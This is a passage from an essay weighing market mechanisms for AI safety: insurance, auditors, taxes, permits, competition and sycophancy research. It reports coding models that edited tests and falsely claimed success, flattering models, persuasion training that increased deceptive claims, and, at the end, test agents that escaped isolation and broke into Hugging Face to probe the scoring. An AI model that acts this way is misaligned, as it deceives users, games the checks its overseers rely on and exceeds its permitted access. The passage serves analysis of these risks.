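- could lose so much on one accident that they cannot wait and learn from claims;
- face few competitors who could copy their safety research;
- work under clear and strict liability, so that clever lawyers cannot replace safer products.

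Frontier AI has the few large companies, but not yet the other conditions. Existing policies almost certainly exclude damage from the failure of critical infrastructure, and insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. He thinks nobody would be willing to sell companies cover much above $500 million.

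### Which insurance to require

Requiring every AI company to buy insurance would achieve little by itself. If the law required about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to see what claims came in. The biggest developers would set up their own insurance subsidiaries (captives), and nobody outside the company would examine the risk.

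Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for specific catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating, and could not use a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures). The policy could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures. To make sure this cover was available, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) and threaten to make the insurance industry provide a joint policy if the developers refused. Both arrangements exist in nuclear power, although the operators formed their mutual only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

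Developers in a mutual insurer would share the cost of each other's accidents, so each would have a financial reason to object to its rivals' carelessness. But the mutual could also become a cartel. If it charged newcomers too much or refused to cover them, it would keep them out of the market as effectively as a licensing authority could.

Insurance also works badly for dangers that nobody has imagined. Trout notes that insurers did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long Covid lockdowns, but neither did governments. No insurer could compensate anyone after human extinction. Trout hopes that the precautions insurers demand against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the chance of extinction. Better containment of agents is likely to do so. Such precautions are less likely to help against a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because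 it might cause no smaller catastrophe first.

### Private regulators under a public licence

Auditors can examine a model without promising to pay for the damage, so the limits on insurance cover don't apply to them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, have proposed going further and letting private companies do much of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they describe a system that works roughly as follows:

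1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those results.
3. Each developer must buy the services of one licensed regulator, which sets detailed rules for the developer and checks that it follows them.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

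Hadfield and Clark want to use the market to discover how to regulate AI, while an elected government decides how much risk to accept. In their design, private regulators compete for clients. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect a dangerous model can charge less or ask less of its clients, so it has a reason to invest in better methods. Private regulators can also pay specialists more than a government department usually can.

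The weak point is the fourth step, because the government must tell a good regulator from a lenient one. It can do this for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients leak personal data ten times as often as another's, officials will notice within a year. It is much harder to do for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator allows a 0.1% chance of disaster a year and a lenient one allows 1%. Over ten years, the strict regulator has about a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 90%. Officials would usually see two clean records, and developers would see that one regulator was cheaper. The government would have to judge the regulators on something else, such as how often outside testers can get past a model's safeguards, and would need its own experts to do so.

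### California's auditors and the White House deadline

California has built part of such a system. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and that one of the laws' sponsors said they are meant to stop the industry from grading "its own homework".

From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or personal interest is likely to affect their judgement. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

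SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which must prove to a state agency that it can assess the risks of AI systems. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore have some incentive to pay for an audit, but nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it.

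Dean Ball has proposed a stronger incentive, which would protect developers that obtain private certification from lawsuits over their users' misuse of the model (summarised in Bornstein and Bedi, 2026, *AI Cap-and-Trade*). More developers would probably sign up for that than for California's scheme. But victims could not sue the developer even if the certifier had missed something, so the developer would have less reason to look for faults the certifier had not asked about.

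Unlike Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the California laws neither make a regulator compulsory nor measure results. Audits under these laws check a developer's internal controls, but a company could have excellent controls on paper and still release a dangerous model. California does make audits compulsory in at least one area. Companies that run companion chatbots must get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

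OpenAI supported both auditing laws. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed them because it feared that California's rules would differ from the national and international standards still being prepared, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to speed up. It must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

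Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They aim to have the board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

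The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It provides for neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and agree with it on what to test, four months before California publishes its criteria. The deadline will quickly show whether the companies keep a promise, but a company could meet it by hiring a firm with little experience of frontier models.

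### Who pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the developer pays the auditor. SB 813 allows this at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft federal bill has a similar rule. The rule prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but it does not stop the developer from choosing a different auditor next time. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from a client, for example, would keep this year's fee after an unwelcome report but risk losing $30 million over the next ten years.

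Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

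AI laws could copy this arrangement. A state could charge every frontier developer a levy, assign auditors from its register, as California's advisers have suggested, and pay them from the proceeds. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, because two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions, while smoke from a chimney is easy to measure a second time.

An insurer could also pay the auditor. An insurer with $2 billion at stake wants an accurate report, even if the developer would prefer a favourable one, so the auditor would have a reason to be strict. The auditor's expertise would help the insurer set its premiums.

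### Taxing the danger

A tax can make a company pay for harm even if the harm would bankrupt it, because the state collects the money beforehand. Economists call a tax on harm to third parties a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in the 1920s. For the developer in the earlier example, the tax would equal the expected harm: a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, or $10 billion. The $2 billion precaution would halve the tax to $5 billion, so the developer would buy it without being ordered to.

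Trout has suggested a similar arrangement for disasters that commercial insurers will not cover. The government would insure them and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. He acknowledges that for existential risks the premium would be a tax, since nobody would be left to make a claim. He would spend the money on safety.

The tax depends on the 1% estimate, which is difficult to make. If officials put the chance at 0.1% instead, the tax would be $1 billion and the precaution would save the developer $500 million, too little for the developer to adopt it. Experts easily disagree by a factor of ten about such risks. A government that could estimate them well enough to tax them could also use the estimates to decide which models to license. The tax has the advantage of letting a developer carry on with a model whose benefits exceed its expected harm, but it would also let a rich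 developer pay to run a risk that the public would never have accepted.

### Prices and quantities

Officials cannot measure danger directly, so they might regulate computation instead, either by taxing each unit or by limiting the number of units. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) how to choose between these two approaches when the regulator does not know exactly what compliance will cost companies.

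If officials knew everything, a tax and a limit could produce the same result. When they misjudge the companies' costs, the two go wrong in different ways. Under a tax, the cost per unit is certain, but companies may use much more computation than officials expected. Under a limit, the amount is certain, but companies may have to give up computation that was worth far more than the harm it caused. Applied to computation, Weitzman's formula is

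Advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here b is how fast the harm from each extra unit rises as companies use more, and c is how fast the value of each extra unit to companies falls. σ² is the variance of the officials' error in estimating that value, or roughly the square of the error's typical size. If c is larger than b, the result is positive and the tax does better, while the limit does better if harm rises faster than value falls.

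Suppose the value of an extra unit falls by $2 million with each unit used, and officials have underestimated that value by $10 million. Under a limit, companies use exactly the planned amount. Under a tax, they use five units more, because the value has to fall by $10 million before they stop. The ideal increase depends on the harm:

| How fast harm rises with each unit | Ideal increase | Loss under a limit | Loss under a tax |
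|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 4 units | $20 million | $1.25 million |
| $8 million | 1 unit | $5 million | $80 million |

The tax is better than the limit by $18.75 million where harm rises slowly, but the limit is better by $75 million where harm rises steeply. The formula gives the same figures.

The best economic argument for a compute cap is probably that, if models become drastically more dangerous beyond some level of training compute, a tax set slightly too low could let a developer cross that level, while a cap would not. A tax is preferable if each increase in compute adds about the same amount of harm. Officials cannot use Weitzman's result to determine which of these is true, or where the dangerous level lies. They could set a cap too high to prevent the disaster, or so low that it blocks useful models without reducing the danger. The argument also assumes that compute is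 a reliable measure of danger, which it is not.

### Tradable permits, and what the cap-and-trade paper would cap

In a tradable permit system, the government limits total use by issuing a fixed number of permits, and the market sets their price. Companies that can easily use less sell permits to companies that cannot. Several governments use such systems for carbon dioxide, where they work well because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it.

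The danger from AI computation depends on how much of it goes into one model. If ten developers each held permits for 10^26 operations, one of them could buy all the rest and train a model with 10^27. The total would stay within the limit, but the largest model would use ten times more computation than any of them could have used with its original permits. A permit system meant to prevent catastrophe would therefore also need a ceiling for each model, and that ceiling would provide most of the protection.

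In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi instead want AI companies to waste less computation, in order to reduce emissions and help universities and small companies compete. They would cap the power that companies use to run finished models for consumers. They would still let developers train models of any size, because they think a cap on all development would be unrealistic and would damage research.

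Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the computation a company performs for its customers, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. Officials could use the assistance factor to reward clean energy, for example. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, and the benchmark allows one unit of power per unit of computation. A company that needs 80 units of power can sell 20 allowances. One that needs 130 must buy 30, cut back or pay a heavy penalty.

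Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would use less computation under their scheme, because every operation uses up an allowance it could have sold. In their model, if an operation costs one cent and the allowance for it sells for three, a company might halve its use. However, they treat the company's allowance as fixed in the proof. Under the allocation formula, a company that serves more customers later receives more allowances, which weakens its reason to use less computation. The scheme therefore limits the power used per operation more firmly than the total number of operations.

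One of the paper's smaller suggestions, which has more to do with safety, is that a developer pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set period. The state would already hold the money, so it could collect even if the developer went bankrupt. But the deposit could be no larger than the developer could afford, and a fault that appeared after the period ended would cost the developer nothing under the scheme.

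## Whether buyers can recognise and reward safer models

Taxes, insurance and hired auditors would matter much less if customers already preferred the safer of two models, as Verdon expects. For that to happen, customers have to recognise which model is safer and care enough to pay more for it or stop using the other one.

The best formal case for this view is *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first version September 2025), which proves that a user can sometimes do as well with several biased models as with one perfectly aligned model. The proof doesn't assume that any developer means well.

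### Biases that cancel out

Their example is a doctor who asks AI models how to treat her patients. Each model comes from a drug maker. The companies would rather see patients recover, other things being equal, but each also gains when the doctor prescribes its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, Alder and Birch, and we score each prescription for one patient from 0 to 1:

| Prescription | Value to the doctor | Value to Alder | Value to Birch | Average of the two companies |
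|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's drug | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Birch's drug | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A sale adds 0.2 to the seller's score and subtracts 0.2 from its rival's. Neither company wants exactly what the doctor wants, but their biases cancel out, so the average of their scores equals hers.

Mathematicians call the set of all weighted averages of some functions their convex hull. Collina and colleagues require the user's scores to lie in or near the convex hull of the companies' scores. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the world y

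−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

Here U₁ to U_k are the companies' scores, u is the user's score and ε is the largest error. In the example, each company has a weight of one half, and ε is zero. The doctor doesn't have to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

The condition helps the doctor because any honest advice that would benefit her also raises the companies' weighted average score, so at least one company gains by offering it. Suppose she prescribes Alder's drug because she hasn't learned from either model that Birch's is better for this patient. If she learned this from Birch's model, Birch's score would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and Alder's would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. The companies' average would rise by 0.1, the same amount the doctor gains. The companies therefore reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing its own model,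 only when the doctor has nothing left to gain.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the first, the doctor consults every model and could learn the best treatment from a single honest one. In every equilibrium, she then loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model, so an ε of 0.05 means a loss of at most 0.1. The second version allows for a doctor who sometimes picks a slightly worse treatment by mistake. She still does nearly as well as possible if she tells the models plainly what she believes and could learn from an honest model roughly how good each treatment is. In the third version, which is closest to how a hospital would buy software, the doctor tests all the models and then signs a contract for the best one. The 2ε limit then holds regardless of how much she could learn from an honest model.

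They also tested whether the condition is realistic. They asked one language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then asked it again with 100 reworded prompts, which produced slightly different judgements. The best weighted combination of these 100 sets of judgements matched the original with about 52% less squared error than the best single set. When they used film ratings by real viewers as the target, the error fell by about 71%. In small simulated markets, the user usually did much better as soon as a second company entered.

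These experiments are an easy test, because a hundred rewordings of one prompt are likely to err in many directions. Collina and colleagues call them very simple. The team also compared nine language models with people who had answered American opinion surveys, and again a combination of models generally matched a person better than any single model did. This is better evidence that real models differ, though it concerns opinions rather than safety.

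### Biases that all the models share

The doctor can also prescribe nothing. Suppose rest would be best for this patient and is worth 0.65 to the doctor, but only 0.35 to each company, because both lose when doctors get used to treating people without drugs. Alder and Birch then prefer Birch's drug to no drug, and Birch's drug also scores higher in every weighted average of their scores. If the doctor is about to prescribe Birch's drug, neither company gains by telling her to prescribe nothing instead, and adding ten more drug makers with the same preference would not help her.

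Flattery is probably a bias of this kind. If every developer earns more when users enjoy conversations and return, no weighting of the developers' interests will remove their shared preference for pleasing users. Flattery also weakens another assumption of the proof, that the user correctly judges how much each model helps her. For example, a doctor who can't tell good advice from pleasant advice may choose the worst of ten models even after testing them carefully.

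Competition may also make models more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Raghavan that competing generative models tend to produce similar content, even when each performs well alone, although stronger competition can counteract this. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to whether their biases cancel out.

The original proof also assumes that all users want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They find that if each company can adapt its model to each user, and a version of the convex-hull condition holds for each user, then everyone does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the companies have. If each company has to offer everyone the same model, competition can settle into a state in which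 no model gives anyone useful information. A company might hide a fact from all its users because some of them would act on it in a way the company dislikes.

Users of a shared model can still benefit under a stronger condition, which is roughly that the interests of some of the companies are themselves weighted combinations of their users' interests. When Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against survey data, the errors were about 40% larger for the stronger one. This complicates Verdon's argument, which relies on open-source models to keep the market competitive. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer can't adapt it to each user, and the theory gives those users a weaker guarantee.

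### Models trained to win customers

In the doctor's case, companies compete by giving better advice. They could also compete by making their advice more persuasive, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when they do. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories, with two versions for each item. Another language model played 20 members of the public, who commented on both versions and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments.

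Finally, they tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. A different language model checked each text against its source for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points by which a model's win rate exceeds 50%, the rate expected against an equal model.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won | Misleading or false texts before | After |
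|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models became more deceptive in sales and elections, although their instructions told them to stay truthful. After training, one pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. But on social media, Llama won more contests while producing fewer falsehoods, so a model can please an audience without becoming more deceptive.

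El and Zou found a less clear trade-off between sales and honesty than their best-known figures suggest. Their summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points raised its misleading pitches by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of the total. Even the 14% rise amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading, but its sales hardly changed.

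El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again. False claims in elections did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. The sales finding is therefore more robust. Real people's choices also partly supported it. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

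Those people never received the product. A customer whose silicone case turned out to be hard plastic could return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou agree that real users might punish invented claims in this way. Their experiment measures what persuades a buyer before a purchase. That kind of persuasion is most of what matters in an election, but a shop also depends on how customers respond to what they receive.

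The experiment also separates the shop that buys an AI copywriter from the shoppers who read its copy. The shop wants sales, and the trained Llama delivered them. By Verdon's definition, the model was well aligned with the shop. Only consumer law or angry shoppers would give the shop a reason to want a more honest one. OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused to train a model on El and Zou's election material, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

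### Why people go back to a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found that people often prefer advice that makes their judgement worse. A user who pays for a chatbot's advice and wants it to be good may therefore be no better protected than a shopper reading an advertisement.

Cheng and colleagues measured how readily 11 leading models take the user's side. Across questions about personal matters, the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

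Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a model that endorsed their behaviour and half got one that criticised it. People who talked to the flattering model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel.

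People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". They wanted reliable advice and rewarded the flattering model because they thought it gave them that. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not prevent this, and neither did making its tone less friendly.

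Participants in the experiments stated their intentions after a brief exchange, so the results do not show what people do over months. Nobody had to pay or choose between rival products. Someone who loses a friend by following a flattering model's advice may change their mind about using it. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral model for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may reflect dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. Even so, a developer that judged its models by users' ratings after each conversation would have favoured the flattering ones. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct this and suggest that regulators require tests for flattery before release.

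### What customers have done in practice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's manner, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations and small user trials had gone well.

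Users gave pleasant answers high ratings, but favoured reliability once the flattery became obvious. Few subscriptions would have come up for renewal within three days, so OpenAI was probably responding more to public criticism and the fear of losing sales than to sales already lost. This still counts in favour of Verdon's view, because the company corrected a visible fault within days without a regulator having to ask. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But milder flattery might have continued to please users without causing an outcry.

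In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. This was not the version it had withdrawn in April for excessive flattery, and some protesters had practical reasons, such as work routines built around the older model. But much of the demand was for a warmer companion. These customers rewarded pleasantness and familiarity, and they got what they wanted sooner than most regulators could have opened an investigation.

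Programmers have tolerated a more serious fault. In 2025, coding models from more than one company became known for cheating on tests. A model might write code that worked only for the cases in the test, or edit the test itself, and then report success. Users complained but kept using these models because they were also the most capable. At least one critic had switched to them despite complaining that they lied.

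Buying a more capable model that sometimes cheats can be a sensible choice. Suppose one model completes 70 of 100 tasks and cheats on another five, while a rival completes 50 and never cheats. If each completed task saves two hours, the cheating model saves 140 hours and the honest one 100. The honest model is the better buy only if each act of cheating takes more than eight hours to find and repair. Buyers rewarded capability and treated the dishonesty as a drawback. Developers also worked on the problem. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised that they took such shortcuts 65% less often than their predecessor. Customers will pay for a model that cheats less, but not if it is much less capable.

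Some people have changed chatbots because of a company's conduct. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. These customers were mainly rewarding a political stance. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are a kind of safety, but users learned nothing from the dispute about which model was less likely to deceive them or escape its developer's control. The chart counts recent downloads, so it doesn't show how many people cancelled a subscription or were still using Claude a few months later.

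### Looking safe and being safe

Safety researchers have long objected that commercial pressure rewards a system for appearing to do what users want. A developer can satisfy that pressure by making the system behave well or by removing the signs that it doesn't. Training on users' approval stops a model from insulting customers, but it may also teach the model to hide mistakes that customers would have marked down.

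Defenders of markets reply that appearances wear thin with use. Suppose a coding assistant falsely reports success on 2% of its tasks, and its user checks one task in 20 at random. After 1,000 tasks, the user has made 50 checks, and the chance that all of them missed the problem is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

After 5,000 tasks and 250 checks, the chance that a buyer has missed the fault is below 1%. A company with many programmers would get there within weeks and could warn others, so a developer can't rely for long on a model with this kind of fault merely looking safe.

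The calculation assumes that the user can recognise a false report by checking. Users can check code by running it, but advice about a quarrel is much harder to check, because someone who doesn't apologise never finds out how the friendship would have gone if they had. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, since the customer rarely knows whether the old part needed replacing. Much of what people ask chatbots for is also a credence good, which helps explain why participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook flattery for honesty.

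The calculation also assumes, like Verdon's comparison with dog breeding, that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check. If it cheated only on tasks that looked unlikely to be checked, 250 clean checks would be almost no evidence of how it behaved on those tasks.

When buyers can't tell two products apart, they won't pay extra for the better one. The economist George Akerlof described the result in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. Sellers of good cars can't get a fair price, so they leave the market, and the average car gets worse. An AI developer that spent an extra $100 million to make its model honest would face the same problem if customers couldn't distinguish it from a model that only seemed honest.

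Auditors could help by examining evidence that customers can't see, such as a model's training records or its behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Perhaps only a few hundred people could follow a technical argument that a powerful model is aligned, but a bank could rely on their verdict, as it relies on engineers to certify its lifts. Customers might also care about dangers they have never experienced. If researchers caught a model carrying out a well-planned theft in a laboratory test, a bank would have a selfish reason to prefer a model that passed. Auditing would only help, however, if customers could trust and compare the verdicts.

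### How crash tests made safety visible

Car buyers once had a similar problem, since they could not tell from a test drive how well a car would protect people in a collision. In 1979, the US federal government began crashing new models into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, five miles an hour faster than in the legally required safety test, and publishing the scores. Buyers could then compare the safety of cars that all met the legal minimum.

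Europe's equivalent, Euro NCAP, published its first ratings in 1997 with the backing of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. Carmakers complained that the test was too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 did so a few months later. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales fell, and Rover stopped making it before the end of 1997. Rover would soon have had to replace the old design anyway, but other carmakers also redesigned their cars, and within a few years high ratings were common.

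Car buyers rewarded safety once they could see how safe each model was, which is good evidence for part of Verdon's argument. However, the ratings that changed the market came from governments, insurers and consumer groups, which bought or chose the cars themselves and tested them all in the same way. Carmakers had held crash data for decades without giving buyers a way to compare models. Laws also required seat belts and, later, airbags, so buyers were choosing among cars that regulators had already made safer.

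The White House accord, by contrast, does not provide for a common test. Even if every audit is honest, a customer who reads six reports based on six methods won't know which model is safest. A common test would be more useful to buyers, whether a government, a group of insurers or a consumer organisation ran it.

Manufacturers also learn from a common test exactly what to improve. In 2012, the American insurers' safety institute began to test crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that corner. In 2016, the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had good ratings, and only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. Buyers had rewarded a rating that most of the manufacturers had earned without providing the full protection it seemed to indicate.

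The institute could find the weakness by crash-testing the other side of the car, because a car doesn't behave differently when it is about to hit a test barrier. But cars can be built to recognise other tests. Volkswagen's diesel engines contained software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Satisfied owners drove these cars for years without noticing, and researchers exposed the deception only after measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

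## Whether competition makes developers careful about harm to others

Volkswagen's customers got the cars they had paid for, but everyone who lived or walked near a road breathed the extra pollution. An AI model can also harm people who never bought it, even while its developer is still testing it and has no customers for it. Customers' choices protect these people only to the extent that protecting them is also in the developer's own interest.

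### Travel agencies and the supplier of their chatbot

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that competition makes companies careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. If it does, the agency rather than the provider suffers the reputational damage or pays the fine.

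The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each agency negotiates with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone tries to maximise profit. Leaving out the provider's fee, it costs an agency this much to serve one customer:

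cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's, both measured in training examples. The cost that training cannot remove is a, and the cost of accidents that it can reduce is b. β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's particular work.

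Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the rivals lose them. A single owner of all the agencies would not care which of them served a customer, and would spend less. By Tsoy's formulas, a cut in one agency's costs is worth more to that agency than to the whole industry by a factor of

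(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is 1, each chatbot then gets about 53% more safety training than a single owner would choose.

That result supports Verdon's position, but a single owner's profit is a low standard. Tsoy also calculates the amount of training that would be best for the companies and their customers together, which in the same example is about 3.5% more than the agencies provide. If their services were much more alike, the agencies would exceed this standard too. Neither standard includes harm from accidents that no company pays for. Tsoy adds harm to consumers in an extension, but the model doesn't include people who never deal with a travel agency.

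The provider may spend too little even by the industry's own standard. For example, if $10 million of extra training would save five agencies $3 million each, the industry would gain $5 million overall. But the provider has to spend the money before it negotiates the fees, and if it has half the bargaining power, it recovers only $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to share the cost, but each negotiates alone.

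As long as the agencies do some safety training, they make up for what the provider leaves out. The chatbots end up equally safe, but the industry wastes money because several companies pay for similar work. If the agencies leave safety entirely to the provider, the provider's decision determines how safe the chatbots are. Free open models, which Verdon wants to keep the market competitive, also lack a provider with a reason to do safety training for everyone. Tsoy finds that total safety is generally lower when firms use them.

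Verdon would make the deployer liable, but one of Tsoy's extensions suggests that this choice matters less than it seems. If the law moved part of an agency's liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fee to match, and neither would change its safety training. But making the provider liable for harm that nobody had paid for before would usually increase safety training if training could prevent most of that harm. It would also lower profits, which would give everyone less reason to invest.

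### A minimum that companies already exceed

Tsoy also examines rules that set a minimum level of safety. A minimum below the level the agencies already reach changes nothing, and a higher one makes the chatbots safer without leading the provider to do less. If the minimum is too high, the agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules could make AI less safe, but Tsoy does not find this effect in a model with competition and bargaining.

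Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, expects minimum standards to do more damage. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and then stop improving. The agencies in Tsoy's model don't behave this way, because accidents still cost them money after they have satisfied the regulator. Thierer could be right if an official certificate, which Tsoy's model doesn't include, reassured customers enough to make them more forgiving of accidents.

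Tsoy's results apply to frequent, fairly small errors, and the paper explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Its agencies learn about accidents by paying for them, and a company cannot learn this way from a disaster that happens once. Accidents also increase in proportion to how much the agencies use the model to serve customers. A model that its developer is still testing has no customers, so it causes no accidents in this framework.

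### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could attack computer systems, the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

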